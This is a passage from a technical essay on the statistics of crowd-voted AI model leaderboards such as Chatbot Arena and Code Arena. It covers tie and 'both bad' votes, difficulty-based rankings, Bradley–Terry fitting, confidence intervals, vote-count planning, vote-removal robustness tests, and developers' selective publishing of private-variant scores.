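Even a "both bad" rate of 18% could come from very different mixes of tasks. If 18% of requests were impossible for every model and the rest were easy, no battle would separate models by capability. Alternatively, all requests could be equally hard, with each model failing 42% of the time, independently of its opponent. Both programs would still fail in 18% of battles, but exactly one would fail in 49%, so nearly half of the battles would reveal a difference in capability.

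Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what predicts a tie on Arena's text platform in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 chat prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, such as questions with a single right answer. Tie rates at the harder levels did not differ significantly from the average. Across 106,000 battles, the gap between the two models' scores hardly predicted ties. Only the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps had fewer ties, by 4% to 11%.

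These results suggest that a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. In a separate experiment, which also covered Arena's search and image platforms, Tang and colleagues stopped updating scores after ties, and the Bradley–Terry scores predicted later battles slightly better. On the search platform, for instance, prediction accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help. But the study has only one category of tie, so it can't show whether coding arenas should ignore "both bad" votes, which make up most of their ties.

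"Both bad" rates also depend on the models and on what voters expect. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena employee Gostev (2026) counted only battles between the top 25 text models, because two weak models can both fail at an easy request. The rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models to about 9% in the latest period. For expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Gostev warns that people now ask for more, which can raise the rate even while models improve. The fall therefore probably understates how much models have improved on the kinds of requests people made in 2024.

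### Separate rankings and their cost in votes

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate ranking for each category or level of difficulty, but each ranking then uses only part of the votes. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the number of votes, so a category with a quarter of the votes has intervals twice as wide. The arena would need four times as many votes in total to restore the original precision.

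In an extreme example from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), prompts about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6% of those on Chatbot Arena. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the platform would have to collect around a million votes in total. The table below applies the same reasoning to five categories. Its figures are calculated by assuming that votes are distributed like prompts and that a model has an interval of ±16 in the overall ranking, as the leader of Code Arena did in November 2026. The figures for hard and expert prompts come from LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*.

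| Category | Share of prompts | Total votes needed for the same precision | Interval without extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts (text platform) | About a third | 3 times as many | ±28 |
| Reference-based design (Code Arena) | 29% | 3.4 times | ±30 |
| Simulations (Code Arena) | 15.3% | 6.5 times | ±41 |
| Expert prompts (text platform) | 5.5% | 18 times | ±68 |
| SQL (text platform) | 0.6% | 167 times | ±207 |

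A reader can therefore use Code Arena's simulation ranking to rule out weak models, but rarely to choose between two models ranked next to each other near the top. Splitting the simulations into easy and hard ones would make the intervals even wider.

### Matching languages and environments

BigCodeArena's matched rankings address a narrower problem: a vote can reflect the models' choice of technology. Zhuo and colleagues fitted one ranking to battles within one environment and another to battles in which both programs were in the same language. Both were close to the original ranking, although in the language-matched one Claude 3.5 Sonnet was especially close behind the two leaders and GPT-4o slipped slightly.

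This is good evidence that the choice of technology did not determine the overall order. It is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty, since a simple React page and a complicated one both count as matched. Matching can also change the mix of tasks, because two models are more likely to use the same language when the user names one. The matched battles therefore probably include a larger share of requests from people with specific technical requirements.

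The number of votes that remain depends on how often the programs match. If 60% of pairs matched, BigCodeArena's 4,731 votes would fall to about 2,800 and its intervals would be about 30% wider.

### Ranking on hard prompts only

Arena's text platform has ranked models separately on hard prompts since May 2024. A language model checks each prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt that meets at least six counts as hard. LMSYS found that Llama 3 8B, a small model, matched an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind it on the hard ones.

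The criteria are applied to the prompt alone, without checking whether models often fail at it. For example, LMArena lists as hard a request for Python code that finds the first day of the current month and the last day of a three-month period, which is a beginner's exercise. A coding arena is also likely to classify hard prompts as easy, since "build a simple chess game" sounds easy but requires castling, promotion and checkmate.

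The expert category is stricter. To see whether it separates models better, LMArena drew random samples of the overall and hard votes, each the same size as the set of expert votes. The scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on the overall samples, 66 on the hard ones and 84 on expert prompts.

With a spread 1.5 times as wide, one expert vote helps tell the models apart about as much as 1.5², or 2.25, ordinary votes. The true advantage may be somewhat larger, because random error widens all three spreads. But only 5.5% of prompts qualify as expert, so a ranking based only on them distinguishes models roughly as well as one based on 12% of all votes (5.5% × 2.25). The published scores reflect this loss of precision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning led the expert list with 1501 ±26, and the same model without reasoning was third with 1473 ±36, so their intervals overlapped considerably.

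That loss may still be worthwhile for someone whose work is hard, because the overall ranking, though more precise, also reflects easy tasks that matter less to them. A ranking based only on hard tasks makes less sense as an arena's main leaderboard, since many users want simple pages and care how they look.

### Scores that vary with the prompt

Instead of fitting each category separately, an arena can fit one statistical model in which scores change with the prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, gave each language model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt:

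score of model i = b_i + c_i1 · x_1 + … + c_i10 · x_10

Here x_1 is 1 if the first tag applies and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other nine. The tags are the seven criteria for hard prompts plus code, creative writing and mathematics. Each vote helps to estimate the adjustment for every tag that applies to its prompt, so a vote on a complex coding prompt is used for both "complexity" and "code".

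The analysis covers battles among ten models in an Arena dataset of about 140,000 text comparisons, excluding ties. The table gives five models' estimated ranks on prompts with a single tag, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Code | Complexity | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 5 (1–9) | 2 (1–8) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 1 (1–5) | 3 (1–8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 2 (1–6) | 1 (1–8) |
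| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (3–10) | 4 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 3 (1–8) | 9 (6–10) |

The ranks vary a good deal from column to column, but most of the variation could be chance. For problem-solving, eight of the ten models could be in first place. A few results were clear, such as Grok-4's first place for specificity, whose interval contained no other rank. Prompts with only one tag are somewhat artificial, since a hard prompt has at least six of the seven criteria. The intervals might be narrower for common combinations of tags.

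Frick and colleagues dropped the tags. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, predicts a score for every model in the arena from the text of the prompt alone. It can learn from votes on similar requests, so it can rank models on an SQL prompt without a large set of SQL votes. For two larger categories, mathematics and Chinese, averaging its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts produced a ranking close to the one based on votes in that category.

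The team also tested the predictions on new battles by entering a router on Chatbot Arena. The router sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. Its best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model available to it. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles, so the predictions did help match prompts to models, though the gain was modest.

The training used up to 1.5 million votes, nearly four times as many as Code Arena had collected by June 2026, and the predictions kept improving with more votes. A newly released model would also need its own votes before the system could rank it.

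One version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard handles difficulty especially well because it treats ties and "both bad" votes differently. It gives models A and B positive strengths a and b for each prompt, and compares them with an imaginary bad model whose strength is always 1:

P(A wins) = a / (a + λb + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b)

The formula for B is the same with a and b swapped, and ordinary ties make up the rest. A larger λ makes ties more common. With λ = 2, the three kinds of request from the start of this section might look like this:

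| Request | a | b | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 10 | 10 | 32% | 32% | 31% | 5% |
| Manageable for A only | 4 | 1 | 57% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Too hard for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Unlike an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, this version can distinguish the first row from the last, and it uses only the votes the arena already collects. Its weakness is that the imaginary bad model represents whatever voters find unacceptable, and voters' standards rise as they get used to better programs.

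### Fixing the share of hard tasks

An easier option is to reweight the votes by difficulty, as an arena can do by category, so that hard tasks count for a fixed share of the score. LMArena has done something similar with occupations, giving eight fields equal weight in one ranking. It left out the smaller fields because their few votes would have needed very large weights, making the scores unreliable.

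In the example with models A and B, suppose 10% of the tasks are hard and the arena's operators want them to count for 30%. Each hard vote gets a weight of 3 and each easy vote a weight of 0.78. With 10,000 votes, the result is about as precise as one from 6,900 equally weighted votes, so the intervals are only 1.2 times as wide. The weighting would also keep the ranking from shifting when visitors bring easier or harder requests.

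Someone still has to choose the 30% share, and no single share suits every reader. If the arena also published each model's results on easy and hard tasks separately, readers could apply their own shares. A team whose work is half hard tasks would find that A wins 62.5% of battles against B.

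## Turning votes into a ranking and stating its uncertainty

Once an arena has decided which battles count, it tabulates how often each model beat, lost to or tied with every other model. A Bradley–Terry fit then uses maximum likelihood to find the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

### Fitting the scores

Any set of scores implies a probability p_ij that model i beats model j, through the formula that links score gaps to win rates. If i beat j W_ij times, the log-likelihood of all the votes is

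log L = Σ W_ij · log p_ij

where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. A program adjusts the scores until log L is as large as possible. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins, given the opponents it met, equals its actual number. The fit therefore gets every model's total right, even when it gets individual pairs wrong.

A model that has won all its battles has no finite best-fitting score, because raising its score always makes its record more probable. An arena can wait to score the model until it has lost or tied a battle, or add a rule that pulls extreme scores towards the average.

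The basic model does not account for ties. Huang and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's solution, which counts each win or loss twice and each tie once as a win and once as a loss, so a tie gives each side half a win. The alternative is to drop ties. If A wins 45 battles against B, loses 25 and ties 30, counting ties as half-wins gives A a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead, while dropping them gives A a 64% win rate and a 102-point lead.

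Counting ties as half-wins pulls models' ratings closer together. A model rated 200 points below its opponent is expected to win 24% of their battles, but a tie credits it with 50%, so its rating rises. This happens even when the tie was a "both bad" vote, which means the voter rejected its program.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the arena also has to set the scale's position. Chatbot Arena gave one older model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a score of 1,114 and shifted all the other scores by the same amount.

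### Three models that do not fit one scale

Take three models that have each met 100 times, with no ties:

| Pair | Result | Gap implied by these battles alone | Fitted gap | Result predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60–40 | 70 points | 35 points | 55–45 |
| B and C | 60–40 | 70 points | 35 points | 55–45 |
| A and C | 55–45 | 35 points | 70 points | 60–40 |

If each model had a single strength, A would be about 141 points ahead of C and would beat it 69% of the time, but A wins only 55% of their battles. The best-fitting scores are +35 for A, 0 for B and −35 for C. These scores correctly predict A's total of 115 wins, but their prediction for each pair is off by five battles. Such results could occur if C were unusually good at the kind of task that A does badly.

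Now suppose A and C meet 1,000 times instead of 100, and A still wins 55%. The fitted scores become +20, 0 and −20. A's lead over B falls from 35 points to 20, although A and B have not met again and no win rate has changed.

This happens because the fit has two sources of evidence about A and B. Battles between A and B put A 70 points ahead. Battles against C put A 35 points behind B, because A leads C by 35 points and B leads C by 70. With 100 battles per pair, the direct evidence gets about two-thirds of the weight, so A leads by 35 points overall. The 900 extra battles make the comparison through C more precise, which raises its weight from about a third to nearly half.

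Uneven pairing can even reverse the order of two models. If C had beaten A 55–45, A would have been 12 points ahead of B after 100 battles per pair. Raising the number of battles between A and C to 1,000, with the same win rate, would have put A 13 points behind B.

This would not happen if the votes fitted one scale. If A had beaten C 69% of the time, both sources of evidence would give A the same 70-point lead over B, and more battles with C would only make that lead more certain. Pair sampling therefore affects the scores themselves only to the extent that some models do better or worse against particular opponents than their overall strength suggests. Among 90 models of different styles, some usually will.

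University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted several rating systems to part of the votes from Chatbot Arena and another dataset, then compared the rankings with win rates in the remaining votes. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

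Arena still uses Bradley–Terry, but since July 2025 it has weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. If the weights were set pair by pair in the example, each of the 1,000 battles between A and C would count for a tenth of a vote, and the scores would return to +35, 0 and −35. The votes still wouldn't fit one scale, but the scores would no longer depend on how often the platform paired A with C. The reweighting also widens the confidence intervals, because the fit makes less use of the votes from common pairings.

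### Bootstrap intervals

A different set of voters would have produced slightly different scores. The bootstrap estimates how different by reusing the votes the arena already has:

1. Draw votes at random from the data until there are as many as in the original set. Each vote goes back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the scores to this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 1,000.
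4. For each score, discard the lowest 2.5% of the results and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

For the three models with 100 battles per pair, A's lead over B is 35 ±56 points, so either could be the better model. A's lead over C is 70 ±56, which looks like a clear win, but the 100 battles between A and C alone give a lead of only 35 ±68. The fit gives a larger lead and a narrower interval because it assumes that A's wins over B and B's wins over C carry over to A against C, and that assumption looks doubtful for these models. A bootstrap can't reveal this problem because it applies the same fit to every resampled set of votes.

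The width of an interval also depends on where the arena sets the zero point of its scale. If B's score is set to 0, A's score is 35 ±56, and that interval includes all the uncertainty about the gap between A and B. If the average of the three scores is set to 0, A's score is still 35 but its interval is only ±32, even though the votes and the gaps haven't changed. Readers usually want to know the gap between two models, so the interval for the gap is the one to publish.

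Checking whether two models' score intervals overlap is a rough substitute for calculating the interval for the gap between them. On Code Arena's list for 16 to 22 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1772 ±9 points and Qwen4 Max had 1751 ±16, so their intervals overlapped. But if the errors in the two scores were independent, the interval for the gap would be 21 ±18 points, since √(9² + 16²) is about 18, and that interval excludes zero. Two models can therefore be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Comparing many models creates another problem. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still show a "significant" gap at the 5% level, so someone who searches a leaderboard for the largest gap needs a stricter standard than someone who chose the pair in advance.

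### Arena's current rules

In July 2025, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many independent observations vary. The formula needs only one fit, and Arena found that the formula's intervals closely matched those from the bootstrap. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program behind the leaderboards, uses this formula together with the weights for uneven pairing, and runs more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced. Arena releases only a fraction of its votes (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026), so outsiders can rerun the method on real data but can't reproduce the current leaderboard exactly.

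Battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the remaining models. When Arena began counting battles that start in the middle of a direct chat, it found that voters favoured the model on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. To correct for these biases, Arena added a term for each to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but it did not list Code Arena among them.

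The leaderboards show two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position compatible with the confidence intervals, and Arena calculates it as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's

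On the November list, Qwen4 Max had a raw rank of 9, but its best rank was 3 because only the top two models' intervals were entirely above its own. A model in ninth place may therefore not be clearly worse than one in third.

Arena also considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser standard than overlapping intervals. Based on the top ten models on that list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could have ranked anywhere from 3rd to 9th and GPT 6.1 Sol as high as 6th, so they count as tied. Yet the votes favour Sonnet, whose interval (1763 to 1781) was entirely above GPT 6.1 Sol's (1734 to 1752).

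Arena's most recent methodology update, dated 18 November 2026, concerns its Agent Arena leaderboard, which is not based on votes. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a collection of companies' announcements, the update made these changes:

- An overall Agent Arena Index now appears alongside six narrower ones: Agentic Work, Coding, Chat, Task Outcomes, Tool Use and Steering.
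- Arena anchors the scores to a set of established models, so that a model's score does not fall merely because the average competitor has improved. Readers can switch to the raw scores.
- The measure called Confirmed Success is now Task Completion, with the same definition.
- Arena retired the measure of how often models call tools that don't exist, because leading models now rarely do so.

The announcement lists no change to how Code Arena turns votes into a ranking, so the July 2025 weights and intervals still apply there. The new names do make it easier to confuse a model's place on the Coding index with its place on Code Arena, though the two are based on different kinds of evidence.

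### How many votes a gap needs

A confidence interval describes votes that an arena already has. To plan how many to collect, an arena can use a rule from Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

n = 2.63 / d²

Here n is the number of decisive votes (excluding ties) between two models, and d is the preference margin, the distance between the win rate and 50%. A 60% win rate has a margin of 0.10 and needs 263 decisive votes.

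The rule follows from the standard error of a win rate, which is 0.5/√n for n votes when the rate is near 50%. To be significant at the 5% level, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Chance will push some results closer to 50% than the true rate, so for a 90% probability of a significant result, the true rate must be another 1.28 standard errors away. Its distance from 50% is then d = 3.24 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives the rule.

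| Score gap | Win rate | Margin d | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 0.007 | 51,000 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 0.029 | 3,200 |
| 35 points | 55.0% | 0.050 | 1,000 |
| 77 points | 60.9% | 0.109 | 220 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The 5-point row matches the gap between the two leaders on Code Arena in November. Those two models had about 7,000 votes combined across all opponents. The 77-point row matches the gap between Qwen4 Max and Qwen 3.8 (Max 0902).

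These numbers apply if only direct battles count. A Bradley–Terry fit also uses the two models' battles against others, so it needs far fewer votes when the single-scale assumption holds. In an arena of ten closely matched models that all meet equally often, each pair needs only a fifth as many battles. A 20-point gap then requires about 640 battles per pair, or 29,000 in the whole arena.

Ties change the calculation too. On a leaderboard that counts ties as half-wins, a 20-point gap means a margin of 0.029 over all battles. If 26% of battles are ties, as on WebDev Arena, the margin among the decisive ones is 0.029 / 0.74, or 0.039. The arena then needs about 1,700 decisive votes, or 2,400 battles in total. Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the margin, but it also reduces the variance of the scores, which offsets the smaller margin. Lee's paper instead suggests that the smaller margin raises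 the number of battles needed.

The rule also assumes that votes are independent, that the mix of prompts stays the same, and that no bias affects all the votes at once. To check independence, Lee compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow votes on the same prompt to be related, and found almost no difference. But in that data, nearly every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different prompt, so the check had little chance of finding a difference. It also didn't test whether votes from the same person are related.

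In Lee's calculations for a margin of 0.05, a correlation of just 0.0001 across all the votes raises the number of votes needed from 1,051 to 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough. An influence that all voters share, such as a sample prompt that suits one model, doesn't average out as votes accumulate.

Arena operators rarely know the margin in advance. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50, for which the rule requires 731 votes. With 50 votes, though, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. About 66 votes would be enough if it were 70%, but no number would be enough if it were 50%. A pilot this small can identify a large gap, but it can't be used to estimate how many votes a small gap would require.

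Choosing prompts strategically may not reduce the number of votes needed either. Lee proves that if the difference between two models is spread evenly over many kinds of prompt, no allocation of votes is substantially better than following the natural mix. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, the arena can find them with a small first round of votes and use the remaining votes on them. In a simulation that reused old votes, this method did not help on Chatbot Arena, but on MT-bench, a set of 80 curated questions, it raised the average probability of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%.

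### Close comparisons on BigCodeArena

Lee found that 41% of model pairs on BigCodeArena had margins of at most 0.10, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. One might conclude that running the programs makes models harder to tell apart. The two figures are not comparable, however. The BigCodeArena figure is 27 of 66 pairs, and includes any pair with at least 10 decisive votes. The Chatbot Arena figure is 6 of 34 pairs, all with at least 200. (Ten models, the number Lee gives for BigCodeArena, can form only 45 pairs. Either the data contains more models or the count includes some pairs twice.)

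With 10 votes, the observed margin is a poor estimate of the true one. A model that would beat its opponent 65% of the time in the long run has a 46% chance of winning four to six of ten battles, which would wrongly put the pair in the close group. Two equally good models have a 34% chance of a more lopsided result, which would wrongly exclude them. With 200 votes, both mistakes are much rarer.

The Chatbot Arena pairs with 200 or more votes are also a selected group. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, which would lower the share of close pairs in that group.

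The finding that BigCodeArena has too few votes holds up. Half of its close pairs had an observed margin of 0.049 or less, and Lee's rule requires at least 1,100 decisive votes per pair to detect a margin that small. (The paper gives 1,364, which fits a 95% chance of detection better than the stated 90%.) The platform's 4,731 votes, including ties, average 72 for each of the 66 pairs. Its ranking can separate strong models from weak ones, but most of the close pairs remain undecided, which does not show that the models in them are equally good.

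### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every possible group of votes is out of the question, so they adapted a shortcut from statistics:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Choose a model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between these two models. A surprising result has more effect than an expected one. If the fit gave a model a 90% chance of winning, its loss pulls nine times as hard as its win would have.
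4. Sort the votes by this estimate and remove those that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
5. Fit the scores again without them and check whether the order has changed.

The last step ensures that every reversal they report is real. The method can miss some reversals, though, because a group of votes may have a large combined effect even when no single vote in it does. A ranking that passes the test may therefore still be fragile. The test takes less than three minutes on a laptop for 50,000 votes.

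On WebDev Arena, removing 18 of 10,501 votes was enough to swap first and second place. The other datasets varied widely:

| Dataset | Who decided the winner | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Voters | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
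| WebDev Arena | Voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | Voters | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Expert annotators | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result shows that first place can be fragile even without careless voters. Game results don't depend on votes, but the best teams are close in strength, so a few games decide their order.

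The same is true of Chatbot Arena, where the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two votes in question were losses by one of them to the much weaker Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Both prompts were about programming. One user asked how to make an installable Python package, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. A newer model, GPT-5.1, rated the GPT-4 answer higher both times, so the votes may have been mistakes or reflected unusual tastes. When Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's battles from the data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. Without the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63.

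The percentages in the table exaggerate the differences between datasets. In every Chatbot Arena case that Huang and colleagues examined, the removed votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places, but the percentage is calculated out of the votes on all models. Adding 50,000 battles between models at the bottom of the list would halve Chatbot Arena's percentage without making its first place any less secure. MT-bench has only six models, so each model has a large share of the votes and MT-bench's percentages are higher. Dividing the number of removed votes by the number of votes that involve the top two models would be more informative.

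### Why this differs from sampling error

Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and A wins 5,100. Its win rate is 51% ± 1 percentage point, so its lead is just about significant. Removing 200 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, would leave the models tied at 4,900 wins each. If the 200 votes were chosen at random instead, about 102 would be A's wins and 98 its losses, so A would stay ahead.

With a million battles and the same win rate, the interval shrinks to ±0.1 points, and A's lead is clearly statistically significant. Yet removing the right 2% of battles would still erase it. More votes reduce sampling error but don't change the share that must be removed, which depends on the preference margin. With enough votes, a small lead can therefore be statistically significant even though removing a small share of them would erase it.

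In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of each dataset. WebDev Arena's leader stayed first in every trial, although each one removed about 105 votes, nearly six times as many as the 18 chosen deliberately. Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 trials.

They also repeated the removal test with ranks based on confidence intervals, where models share a place unless one interval is entirely above the other. On WebDev Arena, removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, changed the group in first place. The paper says the leader was initially alone there, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that removing 18 votes put another model ahead of it. After that removal, the leader's interval could no longer have been entirely above the other model's. Removing 160 votes is therefore enough to change the group, but 160 can't be the minimum.

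A worst-case removal is unlikely to happen by accident, so the 18-vote result does not mean there was a good chance that WebDev Arena ranked the wrong model first. The test matters because arenas remove votes non-randomly, dropping duplicates, sessions in which nobody ran the code, and users who seem to vote arbitrarily. If a filter removes more wins of one model than of another, a small lead can disappear even if its interval was narrow. Deliberately adding votes can also erase a small lead.

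### Checks before publishing a rank

An operator can run all of these checks on votes it already has:

1. **Compare predicted and observed results for each pair.** For each pair, square the difference between actual and predicted wins and divide by n · p · (1 − p), where n is the number of battles and p the predicted win rate. Add up the results. If the votes fit one scale, the total should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of models, plus one. In the three-model example, the total is 3.0 and the expected value is 1. Chance alone would produce a mismatch that large about one time in twelve, so 100 battles per pair are not quite enough to reject a single scale.
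2. **Fit the scores with and without equal weights for the pairs.** If two models swap places, their order depends on which opponents the platform gave them, and the leaderboard should not present it as settled.
3. **Change the treatment of ties.** Fit the scores again without any ties, and then without only the "both bad" votes. A model that drops in the second case owes part of its rank to failures it shared with stronger opponents.
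4. **Resample people instead of votes.** If a bootstrap draws whole users, with all their votes, the intervals allow for the fact that one person's votes reflect one taste. They will be noticeably wider if a few people cast many of the votes, as BigCodeArena's volunteers may have done.
5. **State what the votes could have detected.** For a gap that is not significant, publish the smallest gap the arena had a 90% chance of finding. With 500 direct decisive votes, that is about 50 points, so a "tie" between two such models could hide a substantial difference.
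6. **Run the removal test and read the votes it selects.** If they come from many users and look like ordinary disagreements, the lead is simply small. If most come from one user, one prompt or one day, the operator should find out why before publishing the rank.

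## Protecting the ranking from selective entry and vote manipulation

A Bradley–Terry fit assumes that voters pick the program they prefer and that developers don't choose which of their scores are published. Someone with enough to gain may violate either assumption.

### Who gains from a high rank

A high rank brings a developer publicity, customers and investors, and small differences in score decide it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when it was written, the top model on Arena beat the 20th in only 58% of battles. That win rate corresponds to a score gap of 56 points, or about three points per place, so a small change in score can move a model several places.

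Arena has a financial interest too. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than triple the December figure, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so the total for a full year may differ from the annualised figure.

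Some of Arena's customers are companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, but revenue alone doesn't prove that Arena favours anyone. Evidence of favouritism has to come from how an arena admits, samples and scores models. Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair, since a ranking that looked bought would be worth little to its customers. The best-documented complaints concern a period that ended in April 2025, before Arena's paid service began.

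### Publishing the best of several scores

Those complaints come from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena that draws on 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models the arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals.

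Developers can test unreleased models on the arena under codenames. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only one. Singh and colleagues traced 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google, one to the start-up Reka and none to university labs between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. These counts exclude private variants on Arena's code platforms.

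If a developer tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests two identical copies of a model whose true score is 1750, and each measured score is equally likely to be 8 points too high or 8 points too low. A single copy's score would average 1750. The higher of the two scores is too low only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published score averages 0.75 × 1758 + 0.25 × 1742 = 1754, four points above the true score.

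Real errors can take any size. The next table assumes that they are normally distributed and that each copy has a confidence interval of ±16, as Code Arena's leader did in November 2026.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points |
| 5 | 9 points |
| 10 | 13 points |
| 27 | 16 points |
| 50 | 18 points |

On the November list, 13 points would have lifted the model in ninth place roughly level with the one in seventh.

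Singh and colleagues tried this on the real platform with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

### Unequal sampling and access to data

Arena also decides how often each model appears. The most heavily sampled models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. These are single-day peaks, so they exaggerate the usual differences.

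Extra battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more data. A company that serves its model through its own interface receives every prompt the model gets, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%.

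To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a small model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% and 65.9% compared with 66.5% without it. The training therefore seems to have made the model better at answering Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. Repeated prompts may add to the advantage, since 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January.

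The audit also found that Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model's score reflects only the prompts users submitted while it was active.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings, including the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the table above gives nearly the same result if each variant gets 3,000 votes and 35% of them are ties.

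The estimates differ so much because Arena's estimate includes only the effect of luck, while the simulated variants also differ in quality. A developer that finds and publishes a better model isn't misleading anyone. The Decoder quotes Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models match people's preferences. But a rival with only one entry can't pick the best of several variants.

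Arena's other replies vary in strength:

- **Identical copies.** Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two Aya-Vision-8B copies overlapped. This is true, and chance alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points between such copies. But that chance variation is exactly what a developer exploits by publishing the higher score.
- **Open models.** Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. The smaller figure leaves out open-weight models whose training data or code isn't public. Adding the paper's own figures for both groups gives 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree.
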